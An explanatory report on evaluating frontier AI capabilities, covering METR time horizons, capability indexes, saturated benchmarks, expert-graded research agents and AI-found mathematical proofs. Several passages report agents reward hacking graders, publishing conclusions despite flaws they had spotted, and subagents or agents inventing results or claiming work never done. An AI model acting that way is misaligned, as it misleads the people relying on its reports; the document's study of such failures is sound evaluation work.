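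Today's leading models passed that stretch long ago, so the flat part mostly affects comparisons with older ones. It matters more whether the line stays straight for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond that. If difficulty hardly rises between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement could raise an agent's horizon across that whole range and look like a large one. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons could appear to stall while agents kept improving.

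Human time predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks overall, but it can be a much weaker predictor elsewhere. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compared human times with difficulty for AI on 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks and found a correlation of only about 0.42. METR also found a low correlation on video-understanding tasks. Before stating a horizon for a new field, an evaluator should plot difficulty against human time to check for a clear relationship.

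### Combining benchmarks into one index

A capability index gives each AI model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the best-known example, and Kinniment and colleagues include one of their own, the MCI. Such indexes usually draw on item-response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human exams. In a simple version, the expected score is

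S = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer estimates all the values together, by looking for those that best reproduce the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose benchmark A has difficulty 0, benchmark B has difficulty 2, and a is 1 for both. Model X took only A and scored 73%, so its capability is 1. Model Y took only B and also scored 73%, so its capability is 3. The formula predicts that Y would score 95% on A and that X would score 27% on B. The comparison depends on other models having taken both benchmarks, because their scores are the only evidence that B is harder.

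The time horizon has almost the same formula as an index. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, whereas an index infers it from the AI models' results. An index can therefore include benchmarks for which nobody has timed people, but its units have no meaning outside the index, since adding 100 to every C and every D would leave all the predictions unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian estimated capabilities on METR's tasks using an index's method, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a better record of relative ability than of the exact number of hours.

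If every benchmark in an index tests programming or mathematics, a higher index value is evidence only of better programming and mathematics, however many benchmarks the index includes. The choice of benchmarks can also affect how fast progress appears. Epoch AI found an acceleration in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their recent training on that setup, which may explain the difference, but Epoch AI also had too little earlier data to detect a change reliably.

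Anyone who compares models by a single number also assumes that they differ mainly in one general ability. This assumption has some support, since Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. But a model can lead an index and still fall short at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two with the highest index values, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

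### Saturation and faulty tests

A benchmark becomes less informative well before any model reaches 100%. In the example above, increasing a model's capability from 3 to 4 raises its score on benchmark A from 95% to 98%. The same increase in the middle of the range, from −0.5 to 0.5, would raise the score from 38% to 62%. Near the top, a three-point gain can reflect a large advance, but it can just as easily come from chance or a few badly written tasks.

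Time horizons have the same problem, because their accuracy depends on having enough tasks near the horizon. Suppose only 20 tasks are about as long as an agent's horizon, and the agent passes half of them. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 28% to 72%. With β = 0.6, the horizon is then uncertain by about a factor of three in each direction.

Most of the tasks in METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how estimates became imprecise once models could handle tasks longer than these. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

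Small choices in the analysis also start to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% difference between two leading models may therefore reflect the fitting method as much as the models. A fair comparison needs both figures to come from the same version of the tasks and analysis.

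Tests that reject correct solutions lower the highest score an agent can legitimately earn. Suppose 6 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have such tests. An agent that solves every task correctly scores 94. An agent that scores 90 has failed 4 of the 94 sound tasks, and one that scores 92 has failed 2, so the second agent makes half as many real errors with a score only two points higher. A score of 97 would be suspicious, because the agent would have had to pass at least 3 of the faulty tests by giving the particular answers they accept. The most likely explanation would be that it had seen those answers in training.

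Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). AI models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could come partly from memory. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, so a failure could be due to an error in the tests. Some older results are still useful. An agent that scored 20% was clearly worse at these repairs than one that scored 70%, but small differences between the best agents no longer meant much.

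Graders can also be too lenient. An agent may satisfy the automatic check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for this, and several people then check the suspicious ones. For Time Horizon 1.1, it also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or the task was easy to cheat on. Evaluators who report a score should say how they looked for such problems, because stronger agents are often better at finding loopholes.

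### Passing tests and producing code that people would accept

Even a sound test checks only part of what makes a software change good. A change can fix the bug and pass every test but still be hard to read, duplicate existing code, or lack documentation. A project's maintainers check for these problems before they merge the change into its official version.

METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes from SWE-bench that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected about half. This is a large gap, since the benchmark counts all of these changes as successes. Some of the rejected changes might need only minor edits, so the agent may still have saved time. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so a fair comparison would put human solutions through the same review, ideally without telling the reviewers who wrote each one.

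Rejections can shorten a time horizon by a larger percentage than the rejection rate. Suppose maintainers reject 30% of passing solutions, whatever the length of the task. To produce acceptable work half the time, the agent must pass the tests 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 71% of the time. With h = 27 hours and β = 0.6, it does so on tasks of up to about 9.4 hours, which cuts the horizon by nearly two thirds. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every length, there would be no 50% horizon, since the agent would need to pass the tests every time. The doubling time would be unaffected as long as β and the rejection rate stayed the same across generations of AI models. If newer models also write cleaner code, the horizon for acceptable work grows faster than the published one.

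Some benchmarks now score AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. One is *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Comparing that figure with a SWE-bench score can't measure the gap between passing tests and being merged, because the two benchmarks also use different tasks. Measuring the gap requires grading the same solutions both ways, as METR did in its review.

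A merge decision is still a judgment about finished code. Maintainers can tell whether a change suits their project, but for research software they may have no view on whether the experiment it supports was worth running.

### Tests that last for days

As agents improve, benchmarks need longer tasks. Epoch AI's MirrorCode provides them for programming, and ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) provides 134 across six areas: science and machine learning, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Agents can work on each EdgeBench task for at least 12 hours. The recorded human effort averages 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320 hours.

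The agent works in one isolated environment and can submit its work at any time to a second one, where a judge runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback. The agent can then revise and resubmit. The system also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the results, so the researchers can follow its progress.

Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows an S-shaped curve,

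S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is now the agent's own working time, S_max is the score it would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β is the steepness of the curve, unrelated to the β in the time horizon. Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is 3 hours and β is 1. The agent has 30 points after 3 hours, 48 after 12 and 53 after 24, so the second 12 hours add only 5 points.

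ByteDance Seed tested five AI models, and the curve fitted each one's average almost perfectly. When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted scores for the remaining hours to within one point on a 100-point scale. An evaluator could therefore stop many runs early and estimate the rest. The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the close fit suggests, because three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, and an average of best-so-far scores can only rise, which makes a smooth curve likely. Results for single tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, so the formula can't predict when an agent will solve a particular problem.

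*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' speed of learning has roughly doubled every three months since September 2025. This figure from ByteDance Seed measures how quickly agents raise their scores during a run, whereas METR's similar figure of 3.6 months measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. The average of 57.2 human hours does not imply a 57-hour horizon. Agents earn partial scores, and calculating a horizon would require a pass mark for each task and human times measured under the same conditions.

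The choice of tasks limits what the results can show about research. ByteDance Seed looked for tasks on which no current agent could reach the maximum score and steady feedback would help an agent improve. In the science tasks, agents form hypotheses, choose statistical models and check them against noisy data. Many of these problems have no known best answer, but agents can still submit their work to the judge and learn whether it has improved. Agents that kept building on their own experience did better than agents that restarted several times, which suggests that they used feedback that open-ended research seldom provides.

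## Setting agents open research questions and having experts grade the results

Evaluators can test open-ended work by giving an agent a research question that nobody has publicly answered and asking experts to grade the paper it writes. The agent has to choose a method and decide when the question is settled, without the running scores that EdgeBench provides. CRUX, a group of researchers from universities, government and non-profits, calls these tests open-world evaluations. The tests use long, realistic tasks, and people study a few runs closely instead of averaging over hundreds. The group surveyed ten of them in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* and ran one of its own, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. Its second experiment, by Kirgis and colleagues, was about AI research.

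### Designing the test

The agent must not be able to remember the answer or look it up. Kirgis and colleagues used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers published in 2025, removed each paper's method from its code, and blocked 160 web addresses that might reveal it. Published papers are easier to find, but the test becomes unreliable once developers train models on data recent enough to include them.

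Whoever writes the question decides how much of the research is left for the agent. The original authors wrote both NeurIPS questions without pointing to promising methods, but the Toronto question was still detailed. It asked for a detector that raised an alarm only when a model's accuracy fell and that exploited something peculiar to tabular foundation models. An agent given this question doesn't have to discover that false alarms are the hard part.

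When an agent has to find its own research question, the description of the research area matters a great deal. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system of this kind, developed over 13 runs. In one run, the instructions set the field to computer science, and 11 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about computer systems. By a later run, Fujimura had replaced the field with a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates were about those. Other instructions also changed between the runs, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but an evaluator could easily mistake the effect of one sentence for the agent's own taste.

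The budget should be large enough that running out of it can't explain a failure. Kirgis and colleagues set theirs with the help of the original authors, who knew roughly how much computing the questions needed. A ResearchGym run normally had 12 hours and $10 of model use, so a failure could mean that the agent ran out of time or money. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked this by giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10. The results didn't improve, and the agents spent much of the extra time on retries.

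Kirgis and colleagues changed their scaffold only in ways that would help with machine-learning research in general, because a scaffold built around the question would include research decisions that the agent is supposed to make. People usually have to step in at some point, and a log of every intervention lets readers separate repairs from research help. Restarting crashed software doesn't compromise the test, but suggesting a better dataset would do part of the agent's job. Collecting forecasts before the run also helps, because almost any result looks predictable afterwards.

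### Grading by program

Automatic scoring needs a numerical result, but ResearchGym shows how open-ended an automatically scored task can be. The agent gets a paper's data, its scoring program and earlier methods, and has to invent a better one. It can use any approach. The paper's own method is withheld, and its score shows what the human authors achieved. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, mostly the same problem on different data.

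An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each task. It beat the strongest existing method in 1 of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, each run in its developer's scaffold, completed more sub-tasks but were similarly unreliable.

The one success was mixed. The task was to explain the predictions of time-series models, and it had two measures. The agent beat the existing method by 31% on one and fell 8% short of it on the other, and the reported improvement of 11.5% is the average of the two. Scores given as a share of the human result can also mislead. On one measure of continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, the best run reached 93% of the human authors' score, but the existing method in the agent's starting files already reached 99%.

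Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the agent lacked ideas or couldn't carry them out. They gave it the central idea of each withheld method, but no code or settings, and it still failed to beat the existing methods. They concluded that execution was the bigger obstacle. In one of these runs, the agent understood the hint and planned accordingly, but its generator never produced any data.

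The conclusion rests on one hinted run per task, and the results vary. On a task about text from materials science, the hinted run reached 83% of the human score, while the best of three ordinary runs reached 49%, so ideas probably mattered there. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, the agent also kept proposing the same recipe under different names, which the researchers discovered only by reading the runs.

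### Grading by blind reviewers

Blind peer review can grade papers whose merit no program can measure. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from Sakana AI, produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it by prior agreement. Zochi, a system from Intology, produced a paper that was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare that manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped reply to the referees.

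An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers the system wrote. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance. The chance that at least one of three gets in is

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

and with ten papers it is 89%. AI-written papers are cheap, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. The makers of The AI Scientist-v2 disclosed all three submissions, but Fujimura notes that they had first selected the most promising outputs. Chance plays a large part even without selection, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed.

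Reporting every run removes the selection problem. Fujimura froze the system after a pilot and reported five consecutive runs, all of which went from choosing a question to a revised paper. External AI reviewers, which read only the papers, rated them at or near workshop level. Fujimura also disclosed deciding to count the pilot after seeing three of the later results. The experiment is better evidence that the system reliably finishes papers than that the papers are good.

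### Grading by people who have worked on the same question

A shadow evaluation gives an agent the question of an unpublished paper and has that paper's authors grade the agent's answer. They have spent months on the question, so they can tell whether the agent made progress, which a referee with a few hours might not be able to do. Kirgis and colleagues ran two in 2026. One used the Toronto question about distribution shift. The other used a question from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The team had asked whether a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights.

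Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Their goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for graphics processors, a Linux machine and open web access. The agents could hand work to subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. They could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

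People intervened three times: to fix a bug that kept crashing the sessions, to add the sixth day by extending the deadline 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. The original authors then filled in a NeurIPS review form.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Distribution-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
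| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

An overall score of 4 would have meant borderline acceptance, so neither paper came close to being accepted. Both agents still completed the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and collected reviews through the web and e-mail. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. The personas agent's reviewer was interested in one result, that training a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

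The agents failed in five recurring ways: they had poor judgment about what makes a result publishable, responded uncreatively to weaknesses in the design, kept pursuing dead ends, used time and money poorly, and neglected instructions.

The distribution-shift agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after testing them mostly on data with artificial shifts. It had over 100 hours left before the original deadline but never fundamentally changed direction. In its paper, it instead argued that no detector using the model's internal signals could do better than ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called drawing this conclusion from a few failed signals "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alternative detector, but the detector's accuracy measure, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.76 on artificial shifts to 0.60 on real ones.

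The personas agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and try three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. David Africa, one of the original authors, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

Both agents could check their remaining budgets at any time, yet each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit and would have been rejected without review. Each agent had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used it.

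The team disagreed about the cause. Some members saw a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had stuck to their early conclusions too rigidly. The difference matters for forecasts, because a scaffold that forced the agents to start over might help with the second problem but probably not the first. The study design may also have contributed, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

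Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a dataset with real shifts, a clear improvement. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. The team reports no score from the original authors for this run.

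Before the experiments, twelve collaborators who knew the scaffold but not the questions made forecasts. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that the original authors would rate a paper at least a weak accept, and individual answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. Seven of them expected creativity and judgment to be the main cause of any failure. They were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. Seven of eleven expected selective reporting, but the team found no significant cheating. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence pointed the other way.

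The forecasters also gave a median 60% chance of a more modest success, such as a defensible new answer in an unpublishable paper. It's hard to say whether that happened, because the reviewers found a few results interesting but did not think the agents had adequately answered either question. Evaluators who collect forecasts should define such outcomes clearly enough that someone else could judge whether they happened.

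### Sound criticism that the agents did not act on

The agents received good criticism throughout. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews named many of the faults that the human experts found most serious. For example, Africa, one of the experts, objected that the five main personality traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's reviewer had made the same objection. But the reviews listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, narrowing their claims and adding caveats without changing the design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

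This doesn't show that the AI reviewer could recognise good research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A simple test would be to give it the original authors' papers with names removed and see whether it rates them higher. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly returning a "weak reject" where the experts rejected the papers outright.

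Fei and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale with AutoResearchEval. They ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on its 100 tasks, which span seven fields of science. An AI judge read the code, logs and report from each of the 800 runs and labelled failures using a list of 45 kinds. It recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run, of which only 7.9% were engineering failures. In the most common kind, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and reported its conclusion anyway.

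In one task, the agent tested whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had barely learned anything. The agent recognised this and called its headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken very little work.

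Another agent correctly identified its biggest problem but switched to an easier one after a single failed attempt to fix it. Its score was the average improvement over a reference on six sub-problems, one of which stood at −12.1. The agent raised a different sub-problem from 0.38 to 0.79, which added 0.07 to the average. Halving the large deficit would have added about 1.

The 82.5% figure is less precise than it looks. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge's agreement with them was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other reached 0.85 after five rounds of refining the list. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the labels for depth of reasoning and self-review, which include the label for this failure. The judge also had to examine every stage of the research, and an automatic check sent back analyses that were too shallow,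 which may have led the judge to find more faults. Nobody labelled human projects the same way, so it isn't clear how often researchers notice a serious flaw and publish anyway.

Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block a report until the agent repairs the flaw or withdraws the claim, but they didn't test this. If it worked, some of what looks like poor judgment would turn out to be a fault in the scaffold. The block wouldn't help an agent that never thinks of a second hypothesis, because there would be no written criticism to enforce.

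### What two failures can rule out

If an agent succeeds on each question with probability p, and the trials are independent, it fails both of two questions with probability (1 − p)². The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which two failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 = 0.78

Two failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 78%, at 95% confidence. An agent that could answer three out of four such questions would still fail both about 6% of the time. For n failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

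| Failures, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Getting the bound down to 5% would take 59 runs. At $3,000 each, these would cost $177,000 in model use alone. Grading the papers would take experts 177 working days, assuming three days per paper for illustration.

Two failures can still shift a forecast. Suppose someone thought success rates of 30% and 60% were equally likely. The probability of two failures is 0.7² = 0.49 at the first rate and 0.4² = 0.16 at the second, so this person should now favour the lower rate by about three to one.

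The bound also doesn't account for how badly the agents failed. Overall scores of 2 and 1, when 4 is borderline, are stronger evidence of weakness than two scores of 3 would have been. The logs are further evidence, since they show how the agents failed. But the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol can't count as a third independent trial of the same agent, because it used a different model on a question already in the sample.

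### Objections to the shadow evaluations

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa, Nguyen and one other reviewer also co-authored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias but reply that the papers were unambiguously poor. This is convincing for the overall verdict, because many of the criticisms are specific enough to check, such as the missing comparison on real data. Bias could matter much more for a paper near the acceptance line. Independent experts could grade such a paper and the human one without knowing which was which.

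The choice of questions is a further weakness, because both came from ambitious empirical papers and agents might do better on incremental ones. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much AI development depends on this kind of open-ended research. Several of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced their choices and their reading of the logs. They tried to counter this by recruiting collaborators with other views and publishing their disagreements. They also released reviews and logs, except the detailed logs of the project whose original paper was still unpublished.

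A weak scaffold could explain some of the failures. Three of the twelve forecasters said beforehand that a stronger scaffold could fix a failure to reach even the modest goal, eight said maybe, and one said no. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an August *Nature* report, an outside expert says that the system had too few guardrails and that tighter control could solve some of its problems.

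The team's main reply is the repeat in Codex, although they spent less time refining that scaffold. They had also done trial runs on the same two questions and added instructions to address the failures they saw. This should have helped the agents, but the same failures returned. When the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, it made sweeping changes based on a single result, much like the research agents. The evidence suggests that a modest improvement to the scaffold would not have been enough, but it doesn't rule out a very different design, such as one in which a separate agent decides when to start again.

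More time might not have helped either, since both main runs ended with money left over. Greater reasoning effort did help. In the trial runs, which used Opus 4.8 without reasoning, the literature reviews and writing were so much worse that the team didn't send the papers to the original authors.

### Newer models

The strongest remaining objection is that the models tested are no longer the latest. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the work on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Huxiu, the team was still improving its scaffold and testing. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so a poor result from that model could reflect the restriction rather than what it could otherwise do.

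*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) provides the closest evidence on newer models. Ten scientists, most linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each had to establish to succeed. The follow-ups cover subjects including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half are exploratory, such as finding where a theory stops working, so the agent has to decide what experiment would answer the question. Agents had no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times if they judged their own work incomplete.

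None of the 135 papers from nine agents met all the conditions. Only 21 passed the integrity check: 11 of 15 from GPT-6 Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. Recurring weaknesses included checking work too leniently, backtracking too little and reducing the scope of the task. These closely resemble the failures in the shadow evaluations, which suggests that newer models hadn't overcome them.

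The grading differed, however, because the scientists set the conditions but GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own. It may have favoured papers written in its own style, so its lead over the other agents is uncertain. The grading was also strict, since a paper failed if it missed one condition. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions would pass only 36% of the time. The 135 papers covered only 15 questions, so they aren't 135 independent trials. Based on GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers alone, the upper bound on its success rate is about 18%.

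The low pass rate for integrity seems to conflict with the honesty that Kirgis and colleagues observed. Part of the difference is in how integrity is defined. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that the check covers whether reported numbers trace back to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code, so a paper can fail for careless errors as well as invented results. But Lee and colleagues also found many claims of work that the agents had never done. In the shadow evaluations, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case.

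The tests together cover the following models.

| Test | Published | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | February 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Shadow evaluations | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AutoResearchEval | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Into the Unknown | October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |

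Developers have released stronger models since the shadow evaluations in August. By early October, researchers were using Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both of which appear in *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgment. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons on checkable tasks would have roughly doubled between August and early December. The shadow evaluations found the engineering already adequate, so longer time horizons on checkable tasks would not by themselves have changed the result.

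## Testing on unsolved problems and on research judgment

In November 2026, three computer scientists credited OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas for an algorithm that their field had sought for decades. The same month, the model scored below chance on a test of picking which research proposals experts prefer. Both results concern abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss. An unsolved problem has a clear goal but no known method, and a program can often check the answer. Research judgment is the ability to tell which questions, designs and results are worth pursuing before clear feedback arrives. A program can't check this, so evaluators usually compare a model's judgments with experts' judgments.

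### A benchmark of open problems

In July 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematical problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed them and helped sort them into four tiers of importance. A problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in mathematics.

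Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that tests proposed answers. This works for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the simplest cases, the AI must find whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the verifier substitutes them into the equation. Other problems need a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check infinitely many cases. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the AI submits an algorithm for these problems, and the verifier runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

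Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem, with web search, a command line and up to a million tokens of output per run. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Epoch AI retires a problem once an AI solves it, because later solutions would no longer be discoveries. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores.

Percentage scores would be hard to interpret because some of the problems probably have no solution. A verifier can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable. By that estimate, if there were 100 problems, a perfect solver would solve between 60 and 90, and nobody would know whether any of the rest could be solved.

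Four failed runs are also weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. By the same calculation as for the shadow evaluations, they rule out only success rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 53%

per run, at 95% confidence. A model with a 10% chance on each independent run would find a solution within four runs only 34% of the time.

The need for a verifier also limits which problems qualify. Most require finding a specific object or algorithm, and the set is weighted towards combinatorics and number theory. Dan Romik, a member of the editorial board, writes in his commentary for Epoch AI that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would have met the verification rule, but a proof would not. The benchmark could not have scored the proof found with AI in November 2026.

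One problem on the list amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. In papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but never smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, as GeekRadar (2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The benchmark can include this kind of breakthrough because a single counterexample settles the question.

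### What AI and people contributed to three results

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n variables that can each be true or false. The solver gets a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and must decide whether any assignment satisfies them all. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

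OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. So people's visible contribution was mostly to simplify the argument afterwards.

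The second result, VP ≠ VNP, is about two quantities with similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, both formulas have n! terms, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. A standard shortcut computes the determinant in roughly n³ steps. Researchers had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, but could not prove it.

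On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that no fast method of a certain kind exists, both with versions in Lean. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Because the result rules out every such method, no single object could have demonstrated it, and checking it required a proof checker rather than a verifier like Epoch AI's.

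Aaronson's post also covers the algorithm from the start of this section, which finds minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of connections that links every point in a network at the lowest total cost. The new algorithm takes time proportional to the number of possible connections and makes no random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

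People had also posed all three questions, stated them precisely and established that the answers mattered before any of these models started. The models could build on decades of published attempts.

### What the proofs show about research ability

These results are strong evidence that AI can find ideas that experts missed. No model could have memorized the answers, because nobody knew them. Using a proof checker also rules out lenient or biased grading, which makes this evidence more reliable than most benchmark scores.

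It's less clear how new the ideas are. In July 2026, Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques. Thomas Bloom, another member of the editorial board, says mathematics has many gaps between its specialties, and that AI has proved good at filling them. For example, an AI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a question about distances between points, used deep results from number theory in a different field. Bloom doubts that any count of solved problems can show whether AI also invents techniques. Experts have to read the solutions and see whether the methods solve other problems, which may take years.

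Some forecasts of the kinds of results AI would produce are already outdated. Romik expected in July that, for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would be fairly short and would lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. The proof of VP ≠ VNP, which is neither a counterexample nor a rare object, appeared about four months later.

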